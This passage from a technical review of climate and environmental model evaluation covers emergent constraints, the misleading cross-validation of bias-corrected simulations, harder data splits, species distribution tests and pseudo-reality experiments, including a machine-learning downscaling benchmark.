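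That is a weaker finding than an equal fit, because the other models varied in quality. Stainforth and colleagues point out that they had no adequate description of the noise in their scores, so they could not convert the scores into probabilities. The simplified ocean also made the test easier. The calibration phase held the sea surface at fixed temperatures and calculated the heat flow needed to keep it there. The later phases used that heat flow, which helped to keep the sea temperature close to realistic even in a version with poorly simulated clouds.

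BBC online reported that temperatures "could rise by as much as 11ºC". Schmidt and Rahmstorf (2005), in *11ºC warming, climate crisis in 10 years?*, replied that this was not new evidence that climate change was more serious than previously thought. The experiment found that a common set of scores could not rule out very high sensitivities, but not that they were likely. How often they occurred depended on which settings the team chose to vary. Without the changes to the mixing rate, no version of the model had a sensitivity above 8 K.

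Other evidence can count against the extreme versions. Knutti and Meehl used the same ensemble and found that sensitivity was related to the temperature difference between summer and winter, which most of the highly sensitive versions exaggerated. Climates from before the instrumental record can also provide such evidence, as a simulation of the last ice age later did for the American model CESM2.

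### Economic damage

Temperature explains very little of the variation in the income data to which economists fit their damage models. In *The GDP-Temperature relationship*, Newell, Prest and Sexton (2021) estimated 800 model specifications using the same data on income per person, temperature and rainfall in 166 countries from 1960 to 2010. The specifications combined five ways of including temperature (not at all, a straight line, two kinds of polynomial and a flexible curve) with five ways of including rainfall, four assumptions about how long the effects last, and eight ways of allowing for other influences that change over time.

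Every specification went through three tests. In the forecast test, it was fitted to about 20 years of data and used to predict the next five, and this was repeated for five periods. The backcast test reversed the order, predicting five earlier years from later ones. The third test was ordinary five-fold cross-validation, with observations assigned to folds at random. Each test was scored by the root-mean-square error of the predicted annual growth rate.

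A procedure called the model confidence set determined which specifications tied. It starts with all the models and tests whether their errors could be equal apart from sampling noise. If not, it removes the model with the largest error relative to its uncertainty and repeats the test on the rest until it no longer finds a significant difference. The remaining set contains the best model with 95 per cent confidence. The final sets had 60 models in the forecast test, 53 in the backcast test and 32 in the random test.

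Some of the surviving models contained no temperature effect. Even the flexible temperature curve explained only 0.4 per cent of the variation in growth that remained after accounting for stable differences between countries and shocks common to a region. Leaving out a term like that raises the root-mean-square error by about 0.2 per cent, for example from 0.0500 to 0.0501. Such a small difference is hard to detect because wars, debt crises and commodity prices affect growth far more.

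The models that passed the tests were not especially accurate either. The lowest error in the forecast test was 0.0497, or about five percentage points of growth, while always predicting the average would give an error of about 0.060. Of all 800 specifications, 63 per cent did worse than predicting the average. The tests mainly rejected models that gave each country its own long-term trend in growth. One of these was Burke, Hsiang and Miguel's influential 2015 model, which projected a 23 per cent loss of global income by 2100. When Newell and colleagues estimated it on a sample only 4 per cent smaller, the projected loss rose to 49 per cent.

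For a high-emission scenario with 4.3 °C of warming since pre-industrial times, the surviving models in which temperature affects growth gave a 95 per cent range from an 84 per cent loss of income in 2100 to a 359 per cent gain. That range includes sampling error within each model. With central estimates alone, it runs from an 80 per cent loss to a 59 per cent gain. The surviving models in which temperature affects the level of income gave a 95 per cent range from an 8.5 per cent loss to a 1.8 per cent gain, and most of their central estimates were losses of 1 to 3 per cent.

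A small shift in the fitted curve can even change whether a model projects gains or losses from warming. The United States, Japan and China, which produced over 40 per cent of the world's income in 2010, have average temperatures of about 14 °C. In the 2015 model, growth peaks at 13 °C, so warming harms all three from the start. In one of the surviving models, growth peaks at 15.4 °C, so they benefit at first.

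### Why growth effects compound

Let Y⁰ be income without warming and T the warming in a given year. The two assumptions are then

level effect: ln Yₜ = ln Y⁰ₜ + b · Tₜ

growth effect: ln Yₜ = ln Y⁰ₜ + c · (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₜ)

A level effect depends only on this year's temperature, while a growth effect adds up every year's warming so far. Set both b and c to −0.005, so that one degree costs half a per cent in the first year, and let the world become 1 K warmer and stay so:

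| Years of warming | Loss with level effect | Loss with growth effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 22% |
| 80 | 0.5% | 33% |

If the warming instead rises evenly to 4 K over 80 years, the level effect reduces income in the final year by 2 per cent, and the growth effect reduces it by 56 per cent.

Past data could in principle distinguish level effects from growth effects, because the two differ in what happens after a single hot year. With a level effect, income drops and then recovers, so growth is unusually low in one year and unusually high in the next. With a growth effect, income doesn't rebound but stays half a per cent below its old path. When Newell and colleagues also let growth depend on the temperatures of earlier years, the later effects were about as large as the immediate one and opposite in sign, as expected from a rebound. They take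 this as evidence for level effects, but their tests could not exclude growth effects at 95 per cent confidence.

Harding, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues (2023), in *Climate Damages in Convergence-Consistent Growth Projections*, tried to settle the question with economic theory. In the standard Solow–Swan growth model, a hotter climate makes capital less productive, so investment falls. As the stock of capital shrinks, the return on what remains recovers, and growth goes back to its old rate from a lower level of income. They write this as

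Δy = g − λ · (y − y*)

where y is the logarithm of last year's income, y* the path it is heading for, g the long-run growth rate and λ the share of the gap that closes each year. This puts a limit on the damage. If heat takes half a per cent off growth every year and λ is 0.05, the loss levels off at about 0.5/0.05 = 10 per cent, instead of reaching 33 per cent after 80 years and continuing to rise.

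Using the 2015 study's data, Harding and colleagues projected damage of about 6 per cent instead of more than 20. They also estimated a version that allowed permanent growth effects, and found no evidence for them. Theory narrows the range of projections here, as physics does for climate models, but it can also rule out the right answer. For instance, if heat slowed innovation, it could reduce g itself, and the damage would have no such limit.

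Dong, Tol and Wang (2025), in *The Effects of Climate and Weather on Economic Output*, looked at slower changes instead, using data for 1990 to 2015 from more than 1,600 regions in 196 countries. Year-to-year changes pointed to a growth effect, which implied an income loss of about 35 per cent by 2100 with 2 °C of warming. When they compared averages over five or ten years, the projected change in global income was no longer statistically significant, although losses remained in very hot regions. They conclude that the effect of a weather shock fades, and that projections based on such shocks overstate the damage. Adaptation could explain the difference, since a farmer can change crops over a decade but not during a heatwave. However, 26 years of data allow few comparisons between decades, and an effect that is not statistically significant may still be large. The dispute over growth and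 level effects also remains open, since the annual result points towards growth effects, whereas Newell and colleagues leaned towards level effects.

### Emergent constraints

Climate modellers can use emergent constraints to look for observations that distinguish between models that fit the record equally well. An emergent constraint is a relationship, across many models, between something observable today and the models' future response. For example, if models whose low clouds thin out more in warm years also warm more in the long run, measuring how much real clouds thin out in warm years should indicate how much the Earth will warm. An overall score, by contrast, gives weight to many features of the climate that may have nothing to do with its response to forcing.

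Schlund, Lauer and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5*, describe the usual calculation. For each model m, let xₘ be the observable quantity and yₘ the equilibrium climate sensitivity. Fit a straight line through the models' values:

ŷ = a + b · x

Then insert the real-world measurement x₀ and read off the sensitivity. The variance of this prediction is

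σ² = s² · [1 + 1/M + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xₘ − x̄)²]

where s² is the scatter of the models around the line, M their number and x̄ their average x. The 1 in the brackets stands for the scatter itself, and the other two terms for uncertainty about where the line runs, which grows if the real world lies far from the average model. Measurement error in x₀ widens the result further.

Schlund and colleagues used the new CMIP6 models to test 11 published constraints on climate sensitivity, none of which had been developed with those models. Eight of the 11 relationships were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level in CMIP5, compared with five in CMIP6. The resulting ranges for climate sensitivity were on average 51 per cent wider with CMIP6.

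One of the worst failures was a constraint based on how global temperature fluctuates from year to year. It had a stronger theoretical basis than most, a physics theorem that links a system's spontaneous fluctuations to how it responds when disturbed. It explained 31 per cent of the variance in sensitivity between models in CMIP5, but only 1 per cent in CMIP6. Another constraint, based on how low clouds over the subtropical ocean change with the seasons, explained 5 per cent in CMIP5 and 62 per cent in CMIP6. It explained 38 per cent when applied to only the CMIP5 models that its inventors had used, so the result depends heavily on which models are included.

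A constraint on snow has been more dependable. Melting snow exposes darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight and adds to the warming. This also happens every spring, and models that lose more reflectivity per degree of warming in spring also lose more under long-term warming. According to *Assessing Prior Emergent Constraints on Surface Albedo Feedback in CMIP6*, this relationship is as strong in CMIP6 as in earlier generations, while a similar one for sea ice is slightly weaker. But snow and sea ice in the northern hemisphere together add only about 0.25 W/m² per degree to the energy the Earth absorbs, whereas the cloud responses of versions H and L differ by 0.95 W/m² per degree.

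Zhao and colleagues tested their three versions against a well-known cloud constraint, which predicts that models with more mixing between the lower and middle atmosphere today will be more sensitive. The mixing index was 0.72 for H, 0.70 for M and 0.74 for L, so the least sensitive version had the highest value. This does not refute the relationship across other models, which remained significant in CMIP6. But it explained only 16 per cent of the variance there, so much of the rest could come from differences like the one between the two rain formulas.

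Some relationships may be accidental. Models produce many observable quantities, and a search through 100 unrelated ones would turn up about five correlations significant at the 5% level by chance. Models also share code, so the number of independent models is smaller than the total. Across 30 independent models, a correlation of 0.4 or stronger would arise by chance with a probability of about 0.03, but if the 30 amount to only 15 independent ones, the probability is about 0.14.

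A relationship can also hold among the models but not for the Earth. The formula for σ² treats the real world as one more model, scattered around the same line as the others. Suppose every model lacks a process that adds 1 K to the real warming. The models may still lie along a line, but the constraint will give a sensitivity 1 K too low, and its stated uncertainty will not account for this error. Testing the constraint on new models will reveal the error only if some of them include the missing process.

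Schlund and colleagues think something like this may have happened between CMIP5 and CMIP6. In the older models, disagreement about clouds came mostly from the subtropics, and most of the constraints focused on low clouds. In the newer models, clouds over the Southern Ocean account for part of the high sensitivities, possibly because some models now simulate them better. The older constraints may have looked precise partly because the models used to derive them varied too little in how they simulated those clouds.

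## What cross-validation and harder data splits can detect

Splitting a climate record differently can distinguish models that perform equally well on the whole record, but only if the split tests the part of the model that is in doubt. The usual cross-validation split doesn't do this for bias correction, one of the most common steps between a global climate model and an impact study. Cross-validation can accept a senseless bias correction or reject a sensible one.

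### Why the correction drops out

Maraun and Widmann (2018), in *Cross-validation of bias-corrected climate simulations is misleading*, showed why with a few lines of algebra. Let x be a simulated quantity, such as summer temperature at one place, and y its observed counterpart, each averaged over a calibration period (cal) and a later test period (test). The bias in the calibration period is

bias = x_cal − y_cal

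The correction subtracts this bias from the simulated average for the test period:

corrected x_test = x_test − (x_cal − y_cal)

The residual bias is the difference that remains between the corrected simulation and the observations:

residual bias = x_test − x_cal + y_cal − y_test

Grouping the simulated and the observed terms gives

residual bias = (x_test − x_cal) − (y_test − y_cal)

This is the simulated change minus the observed change. The original bias has dropped out, however large it was, and so has the correction.

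Suppose observed summers average 10.0 °C in the calibration period and 10.4 °C in the test period, and a climate model gives 8.0 and 8.6 °C for the same place. Correcting the calibration-period bias adds 2 K, which gives 10.6 °C in the test period, a residual bias of 0.2 K. For a desert on another continent, the model gives 30.0 and 30.4 °C. Correcting these temperatures to match the same observations subtracts 20 K and leaves no residual bias, so the desert data do better on this test than the data for the correct place.

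For rainfall, modellers usually multiply by a factor instead of adding an amount, and the result has the same form:

corrected x_test / y_test = (x_test / x_cal) / (y_test / y_cal)

The test therefore compares the uncorrected climate model's trend with the observed one. This could be informative if both trends mostly reflected forcing, but internal variability often outweighs the forced change over a few decades, and a free-running simulation has its own sequence of that variability. Suppose summer rainfall varies by 20 per cent from year to year. An average over 25 independent summers then has an uncertainty of 4 per cent. The residual combines four such averages, two simulated and two observed, so it scatters by about 8 per cent even if the model is perfect. Ocean fluctuations that last for decades add to this scatter.

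Repeating the test with the periods swapped reverses the sign of the residual bias, so the +0.2 K in the example becomes −0.2 K and the two values average to zero. Maraun and Widmann point out that this cancellation always occurs for the mean in a full cross-validation with parts of equal length. A study that reports the average residual bias over all parts will therefore find a perfect result for any correction.

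### Mozambique's rain in the taiga

To illustrate the possible outcomes, Maraun and Widmann corrected summer rainfall from the global model EC-EARTH to match E-OBS, a gridded set of European observations. They calibrated the correction on 1956 to 1980 and tested it on 1981 to 2005. They had good reason to consider the correction sensible for two places in Norway, because summer rain there comes mainly from large weather systems, which global models can simulate realistically, and EC-EARTH has only minor errors in the circulation over Europe. In the other two cases, they deliberately paired simulated and observed rainfall from unrelated places.

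| | Simulated and observed changes agree, so the correction passes | Simulated and observed changes differ, so the correction fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible correction | Børgefjell, Norway | Bodø, Norway |
| Senseless correction | Rain near Maputo in Mozambique, corrected to the Norwegian–Finnish border | Rain in the Amazon delta, corrected to northern Portugal |

At Bodø, observed rainfall decreased while simulated rainfall increased. Maraun and Widmann attribute the observed decrease to internal variability, which is plausible but hard to prove for one place. If they are right, the test rejected a sound correction. The test's error in the Mozambique case is clear without that assumption. Simulated rain on a subtropical coast contains no information about rain in the northern taiga, but the two happened to change by similar percentages, so the correction passed.

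In *Towards process-informed bias correction of climate change simulations*, Maraun, Shepherd and colleagues (2017) corrected simulated daily temperature in the Southern Ocean to match observed daily winter precipitation in central Europe, on the opposite side of the globe. They used quantile mapping, which replaces each simulated value with the observed value of the same rank, so the simulated 90th percentile becomes the observed 90th percentile. Between the calibration and test periods, precipitation rose by 28 per cent in the grid cell containing Venice, while temperature in the matching ocean cell fell by 0.29 K. Even so, both the averages and the high values of the corrected data looked reasonable in the test period.

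### When cross-validation is sound

Cross-validation works when the simulation and the observations share the same weather. Weather and seasonal forecasts meet this condition because they start from observed conditions, and the held-out blocks only need to be much longer than the forecast's lead time. So do downscaling methods when a reanalysis supplies their large-scale input. The reanalysis keeps simulated local weather in step with observed weather on timescales beyond a few weeks, so most of the internal variability cancels when the observed change is subtracted from the simulated one. This tests only the downscaling method, not the global model that will supply the input for 2090.

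Even for free-running simulations, the test outcome isn't always random. The strongest fluctuations in the tropics, such as El Niño, last only a few years, so a few decades may be enough to average them out. In the middle latitudes, the dominant fluctuations take several decades. Temperature is also easier to test than precipitation, and averages are easier to test than extremes.

In *Interactive comment on "Cross-validation of bias-corrected climate simulations is misleading"*, the referee McGinnis (2018) agreed with the paper's argument but thought it a slight exaggeration to call the outcome "purely" random. Maraun and Widmann changed the word to "mostly". The other referee, Ehret (2018), in *Review of Manuscript hess-2018-151*, found the algebra sufficient and doubted that conclusions from such extreme examples would apply to normal cases. In their *Response to Reviewer Comments*, Maraun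 and Widmann kept the examples, arguing that the Norwegian cases are realistic and that they chose absurd pairings for the other two so that nobody could dispute that the correction made no sense.

Grillakis (2018), in a comment with the same title as McGinnis's, made the more technical objection that with a long enough record, one could calibrate on odd years and test on even years, so that both halves contain the same slow fluctuations. Maraun and Widmann replied that random differences between individual years might still dominate. They would in the rainfall example above, where two sets of 25 alternate summers give the same 8 per cent scatter as two successive periods. Alternating years also removes the forced change, because odd and even years have nearly the same average forcing. The simulated and observed changes are then both close to zero apart from noise, so the desert temperatures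 and the Mozambican rain would tend to pass the test as well.

Ehret also asked how to judge a bias correction under extrapolation if there is no agreed way to judge it in the observed period. Maraun and Widmann conceded that this is "an entirely open question". They recommend checking features that the correction didn't adjust, such as the order of events, spatial patterns and the physical processes behind them.

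Maraun and colleagues give examples of what such checks reveal. In Peru, extreme rain clusters in El Niño years. One global model simulated El Niño reasonably well but not this clustering. Quantile mapping gave the model the right distribution of rainfall but left the extremes in the wrong years. In California, a corrected model reproduced the average temperature difference of 2 K between the Central Valley and a higher site in the Sierra Nevada. The real difference varies widely from day to day and reverses when cold air collects in the valley, but in the corrected model it was almost constant.

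Some faults appear only as the climate changes. Maraun and colleagues studied a climate model whose Atlantic storms cross Europe much too far south, which puts its winter rainfall peak about 20 degrees of latitude south of the real one. Correcting the model's output moved today's peak to the proper latitude. Under warming, the simulated storms move north, and rainfall increases just north of the misplaced storm belt. Because this area is still south of the real storm belt, the rainfall peak in the corrected projection shifted south, the opposite of what the storms did. Comparing corrected rainfall with present observations could not have revealed this error, but checking the model's storm tracks would have. Maraun and colleagues therefore advise choosing climate models with a realistic circulation before applying any correction.

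### Warm years, other regions and contrasting periods

Models that receive observed weather don't have this problem, and for them a harder split can reveal errors that a random split would miss. Researchers commonly hold out the warmest or driest part of the record, whole regions, or a period with a different climate. Each choice resembles a warmer future in a different way.

Holding out the warmest years, or the warmest days, tests whether a model can handle inputs above its training range. Hernanz, García-Valero and colleagues did this in *A critical view on the suitability of machine learning techniques* (2022) for daily maximum temperature at 16,156 grid points in Spain, using only the temperature about 1.5 km up as input. They trained four methods on a random 60 per cent of days and tested them on the rest, then trained them on the coolest 60 per cent and tested them on the warmest 40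 per cent. The table gives the average root-mean-square errors in °C. The logistic units are S-shaped and level off, much like tanh units, and support vector regression fits a smooth curve that flattens away from the training data.

| | Random split | Warmest 40 per cent held out |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 2.58 | 3.29 |
| Neural network, ReLU units | 2.51 | 6.06 |
| Neural network, logistic units | 2.49 | 7.66 |
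| Support vector regression | 2.51 | 5.52 |

The logistic network was marginally the best of the four models on the random split but by far the worst on the warm days. Linear regression did well because the true relationship is close to a straight line, and it might do badly where the relationship curves.

A harsher split isn't necessarily more realistic. Hernanz and colleagues describe a test without any overlap as extreme, because many days in a warmer climate will still resemble days in the record. In another experiment, they shifted the test inputs upwards by two standard deviations, which put 10 to 36 per cent of the test days outside the training range. The error grew by up to 53 per cent for the ReLU network, 263 per cent for the logistic network and 775 per cent for support vector regression. Support vector regression had coped best of the three on the warmest days but was now the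 worst. The shifted days had no observations, so the team used the straight line as the truth, which favours ReLU networks. The reversal still shows that a model's rank can depend on how the test extrapolates as well as how far.

Hernanz and colleagues note that tests that hold out the warmest or driest years usually cover a narrower range of conditions than projections require. Today's hot days are also hot because of the weather, whereas a warmer climate can reach the same temperatures in different weather. Maraun and colleagues give the example of a day at 25 °C, which may be rare and sunny in the present climate but overcast and rainy in a warmer one. A model that learned from sunny 25 °C days may be wrong about rainy ones. Likewise, a single dry year leaves deep groundwater and forests much as they were, whereas decades of drying would change both.

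Holding out whole regions tests whether what a model has learned applies elsewhere. A random split scatters the test sites among the training sites, so most test sites have a training site nearby with similar soil, weather and history. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) uses the distance to the nearest training site as a rough measure of how hard a prediction is. Unless the training sites are a random sample of the whole area, randomly chosen test sites are much closer to them than the places where the model will be used are, so the score is too high. Spatial blocking avoids this by dividing the map into blocks and holding out one block at a time.

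Critics cited in the same paper object to blocking because separating test sites from training sites forces the model to extrapolate. The score may therefore be too pessimistic for a map that mostly fills gaps between known sites. This objection matters less for a climate projection, since the model will have to extrapolate anyway, but it is difficult to design a test that requires the same kind of extrapolation as the projection.

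A region split relies on the space-for-time assumption that a difference in climate between two places has the same effect as an equal change at one place over time. This assumption can fail even if the test region has exactly the climate that the training region will have in 2090. The forests and soils of a warm region have had thousands of years to adjust to their climate, while those of a warming region will have had decades. Bradter and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the spatial and temporal effects of climate on bird populations*, call for systematic tests of the assumption. They report that models fitted in one period have often predicted species distributions in another period well, though with many exceptions, but have often predicted poorly at the sites where something changed.

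The third option is to test the model in the same place but in a different period. The hydrologist Vít Klemeš proposed this in 1986 as the differential split-sample test. To test whether a streamflow model can simulate a wetter climate, modelers calibrate it on a dry part of the record and test it on a wet part. For a drier climate, they calibrate on the wet part and test on the dry one. Unlike a region split, this tests the model on a change that happened over time, including any response of the soil and vegetation. But the contrast between a dry and a wet decade comes mostly from internal variability, so it is usually smaller than the change expected by 2100 and soon reverses. Carbon dioxide levels also differ much less between two decades of the record than between today and 2090.

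### What old species surveys reveal

Species distribution models offer a rare chance to check these splits against real change, because naturalists mapped some species many decades ago and others have since returned to the same places. The models are usually scored by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model gives a higher value to a random occupied site than to a random empty one. Suppose a model gives 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 to three occupied sites, and 0.5 and 0.2 to two empty ones. It ranks five of the six pairs of occupied and empty sites correctly, so its AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

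The AUC depends only on how the model ranks sites, so halving every predicted probability leaves it unchanged. A model could therefore miss a general decline of the species and still score 1. The AUC also rises when a test includes distant sites where the species obviously can't live.

Cross-validation with random splits can badly misestimate a model's AUC in another period. Koldasbayeva and Zaytsev (2025), in *Foundation for unbiased cross-validation of spatio-temporal models for species distribution modeling*, trained four types of model on records of the field gentian in Norway and Sweden from 2003 to 2018, then tested them on records from 1994 to 2002. They compared the AUC from cross-validation with the AUC in the earlier period, averaging over 120 settings for each type of model. The average difference was 0.112 with random splits, 0.029 with spatial blocks of 422 km (the distance beyond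 which the environmental data were no longer correlated), and 0.014 with blocks of sites that had similar climate, soil and elevation.

The choice of split also affected which settings looked best. With random splits, the correlation between the cross-validated AUC and the AUC in the earlier period was close to zero. It was about 0.5 with the 422 km blocks and the environmental blocks, but −0.28 with the 600 km blocks, so larger blocks are not always better. These results cover one plant and two adjacent periods, and Koldasbayeva and Zaytsev warn that environmental blocks may not suit long-term forecasts with major environmental change.

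Santini, Benítez-López and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the reliability of species distribution projections in climate change research*, invented 50 species to get around the shortage of future data. They gave each species a home region and a tolerance for six climate variables, which determined where it would live now and in 2050 under RCP8.5. They then fitted three common types of model to samples of the present distribution, as an ecologist would, and compared the models' estimated skill with their true skill.

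Random splits overestimated the models' skill, especially for the future. Spatial blocks gave an AUC close to the true value for 2050. But blocking failed when the samples covered only part of the climate a species lived in, or when human activity had driven the species out of places that suited it. Both problems lowered the true skill but raised the estimate, because a species that seems confined to a narrow range of conditions is easy to predict within the sample. Blocks can't correct for this, since every block contains the same gap. The invented species had fixed tolerances, so stationarity held by design, and the estimates could be further off for real species. Santini and colleagues also reviewed 92 published projections of species distributions and found that 94 per cent had used random splits.

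Between 1900 and 1939, the zoologist Joseph Grinnell and colleagues trapped mammals at sites across California's mountains, and a team surveyed these and similar sites again from 2003 to 2011. Smith, Santos and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of species distribution models by resampling*, used both surveys to test models of 18 species. Models fitted to one period had about the same AUC in the other period as in their own, roughly 0.8 on average.

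That result offers limited reassurance because the sites had warmed by only 0.3 °C, and on average a species had appeared or disappeared at just 17 per cent of the sites surveyed twice. Smith and colleagues also conclude that skill within the same period predicts skill across periods "positively but unreliably", so it was not a dependable guide to which species' models would work in the other period. When the same-period test used random locations in place of confirmed absences, the correlation between the two kinds of skill for one common type of model was 0.47 when projecting from the modern period to the historical one and 0.22 in the opposite direction.

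Part of the unreliability came from the test data. For the western harvest mouse, the average AUC was 0.59 when the test treated random locations as empty, and 0.92 when it treated only sites where repeated trapping had made the animal's absence very likely as empty.

The climate changed more in Sweden. For *Underprediction of extirpation and colonisation*, Auffret, Nenzén and Polaina (2024) fitted models for 84 plants there to surveys from the early and middle twentieth century, then tested them on surveys from 1990 to 2020. They used the true skill statistic, which is the share of occupied sites predicted correctly plus the share of empty sites predicted correctly, minus 1, so guessing scores 0. The average score was 0.65 in cross-validation and 0.28 in the later period. Species' cross-validation scores explained only 11 per cent of the variation in their later scores.

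The models correctly predicted 82 per cent of the cases in which a plant remained in a grid square, 67 per cent of colonisations of new squares and 27 per cent of disappearances. Every prediction was an extrapolation, because even the warmest square in the 1960s had a lower average of monthly maximum temperatures, the measure the models used, than the coolest square in the 2000s. But warming is not the only explanation for the errors. Farmers had abandoned much of the grassland, and the older surveys were less thorough. Some plants also survived where the models had predicted they would disappear, and these made up more of the surviving species in the squares that had changed most.

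### Scoring the state and scoring the change

Most tests of species models score how well they predict where a species lives at one time. In *Species distributions models may predict accurately future distributions but poorly how distributions change*, Piirainen, Lehikoinen and colleagues (2023) scored the same models on both this and how distributions changed. They trained the models on data for 120 bird species in northern Europe from 1975 to 1999, then predicted where the birds would be in 2013 to 2016. The predicted and observed distributions correlated well, but the models performed very poorly at predicting the changes between 1996–1999 and 2013–2016. The researchers explain that if most birds stay where they are, even an unfit model will predict the near future well.

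A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a species' abundance varies between sites with a standard deviation of 1, and the true changes over twenty years vary with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each survey adds a random error of 0.2. Two models are given the original abundances. One predicts no change at any site, and the other predicts every change exactly.

| | Correlation with the later state | Correlation with the observed change |
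|---|---|---|
| Model that predicts no change | 0.96 | none |
| Model that predicts every change exactly | 0.98 | 0.58 |

The state score barely separates a model with no information about change from one with perfect information. The change score separates them clearly, but even the perfect model reaches only 0.58, because the observed change contains the errors of both surveys. Some of the poor performance for the birds may therefore come from errors in the counts rather than in the models. If the true changes had a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.2, the perfect model would reach 0.96. A fair score for change requires a change that is large compared with the noise, but the observed record contains no warming as strong as that projected for 2100 under high emissions.

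## Testing against a simulated future

A physics-based simulation can supply the strong warming that the observed record lacks. A pseudo-reality experiment, also called a perfect-model experiment, uses such a simulation in place of the real world. Researchers fit a method to the simulated past, as they would to observations, then score its predictions against the simulated future, which they know in full.

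Most of these experiments test downscaling. Researchers take a detailed simulation, often from a regional physics model, and treat its output as observations, such as daily maximum temperature on a 10 km grid. They average the same output over cells of about 200 km to get fields as coarse as a global model's. They fit the downscaling method to pairs of coarse and detailed fields from the simulated past. Then they give it coarse fields from the simulated future and compare its output with the detailed fields for the same days.

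Let X be the coarse fields, Y the detailed ones and f the fitted method. The error in the climate-change signal is

signal error = (future average of f(X) − past average of f(X)) − (future average of Y − past average of Y)

This has the same form as the residual bias that makes cross-validation of bias-corrected free-running simulations misleading. But here X and Y describe the same simulated weather, so most of the internal variability cancels. The change is also several degrees instead of a few tenths of a degree, which makes a wrong response much easier to see.

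The idea is older than the current AI methods. Hernanz and colleagues list a 1999 example by Charles and colleagues, and in 2007 Vrac and colleagues proposed the experiment as a general way to validate statistical downscaling. In 2016, a team at GFDL published its own version for daily maximum temperature in the United States. The team fitted one downscaling method to simulated data for 1979 to 2008 and tested it on 2086 to 2095 in two simulated futures. In the milder future, days over land were 5.0 K warmer than in the past, and the method's average error was 18.5 per cent larger. In the other future, days were 7.2 K warmer, and the error was 38.6 per cent larger.

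The method was still worth using. Lanzante and colleagues, from the same team, reported that it removed about half of the coarse fields' error in the past and 30 to 40 per cent in the future. But these were national averages, and the results varied widely from place to place. In the hotter future, the error on the coast of south-eastern Florida was more than five times as large as in the past, while in Iowa it grew by less than 15 per cent. Iowa had warmed about 3 K more than the Florida coast, so the amount of warming isn't enough to predict where a method will fail.

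### Two versions of one method

Lanzante and colleagues found the causes of two such failures. They compared two versions of quantile mapping, which corrects values rank by rank. The raw version corrects the temperatures themselves. The anomaly version first subtracts the coarse model's average for that time of year, taken from the same period as the day being corrected, and adds it back at the end. The table gives skill scores based on root-mean-square error; higher scores are better.

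| | Raw version | Anomaly version |
|---|---|---|
| Southern Florida in July, past | 42.8 | 39.9 |
| Southern Florida in July, future | 5.1 | 42.1 |
| Colorado mountains in May, past | 29.0 | 21.8 |
| Colorado mountains in May, future | 71.2 | 24.7 |

Anyone choosing by the past scores would pick the raw version in both places. In Colorado that would be the right choice, but in Florida it would lose almost all the skill.

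The problem in Florida arises because the coarse cell covers both land and sea, so its July afternoons are cooler and vary less than those in the small cell, which is all land. In the past, the coolest days needed almost no correction and the hottest days needed the most. After about 5 K of warming, most future days are hotter than the coarse model's hottest past day, so they have no matching past rank. The raw version uses a common stopgap and gives all these days the same correction as the hottest past day. Ordinary future days therefore get a correction meant for extreme ones and come out much too hot. The anomaly version shifts the future days back into the range of past data, where the past relationship still roughly applies.

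In Colorado the same adjustment makes the predictions worse. Snow often covered the small mountain cell in May, and on many of those days the cell was about 10 K colder than the coarse cell, which includes lower, snow-free ground. On days without snow, the two cells had nearly the same temperature. By the 2090s the simulation has no May snow there. The anomaly version shifts the warm future days back among the snowy days of the past and cools them as if snow still lay on the ground. The raw version compares them with the warmest past days, which were snow-free, so its predictions are nearly right. It has no snow data, but at this site high temperature is a good indicator of snow-free ground.

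In Florida the inputs went outside their known range, and in Colorado an omitted factor changed. A user can detect the first problem by checking the inputs, but the second occurs even after the anomaly version brings every input back into range. Lanzante and colleagues conclude that no one could have predicted these breakdowns from an evaluation using only historical data.

### Forty machine-learning configurations

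In a much larger pseudo-reality experiment, *CORDEX-ML-Bench* (Rampal, González-Abad and colleagues, 2026) tested whether machine-learning methods have similar trouble. It compared 40 configurations of 21 model designs from 13 institutions. (CORDEX is an international project that coordinates regional climate simulations.) Some models were deterministic, ranging from boosted decision trees to large neural networks, and produce one detailed field for each coarse one. Others were generative and produce several plausible fields. Diffusion models, for example, do this by starting from random noise and refining it step by step.

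The experiment covered the European Alps, southern Africa and New Zealand. For each region, one regional simulation driven by one global model served as the truth. The inputs were temperature, humidity, two wind components and the height of pressure surfaces at three levels of the atmosphere, averaged to cells of about 200 km. The models had to predict daily maximum temperature and precipitation on a grid of about 10 km from these inputs. The organisers gave participants only the inputs for the test periods, so nobody could tune a model to the test.

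Participants trained each configuration in two ways. The first used only data from 1961 to 1980, to imitate a method fitted to observations. The second added data for 2080 to 2099 from a simulation with high emissions. The tests used later years of the simulated past and the period 2041 to 2060. Predicting mid-century is extrapolation for the models trained only on the past, but mostly interpolation for the others, because it falls between their two training periods.

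Most models reproduced past temperatures well. For the hottest day of the year, averaged over 1981 to 2000, the leading models trained on both periods had root-mean-square errors of 0.3 to 0.9 °C, and most of the 40 models had errors below 2 °C. Adding the future to the training data barely changed most models' scores on the past. Rainfall on the wettest day of the year was harder to reproduce. In southern Africa, the error was 12.5 mm for one of the best models and 75 mm for a small neural network.

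The differences between the two kinds of training appeared in the change from 1981–2000 to 2041–2060:

| | Hottest day of the year | Wettest day of the year |
|---|---|---|
| True change, Alps | +2.27 K | +7.5% |
| True change, southern Africa | +2.74 K | +18.2% |
| True change, New Zealand | +2.26 K | +18.5% |
| Most models trained on history only | +1.5 to +2.0 K | +2 to +8% |
| Most models also trained on the future | within 0.1 to 0.3 K of the truth | about 5 percentage points higher, but mostly still too low |

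Nearly all the history-only models underestimated the warming of the hottest day in all three regions, even though the 40 configurations differed in design, size and the penalty they minimised. The typical shortfall was 0.3 to 0.8 K, depending on the region, or roughly an eighth to three-tenths of the warming. Because the models erred in the same direction, averaging them all would not have removed the error. This shared error is closer to what D'Amour and colleagues call structural failure than to underspecification.

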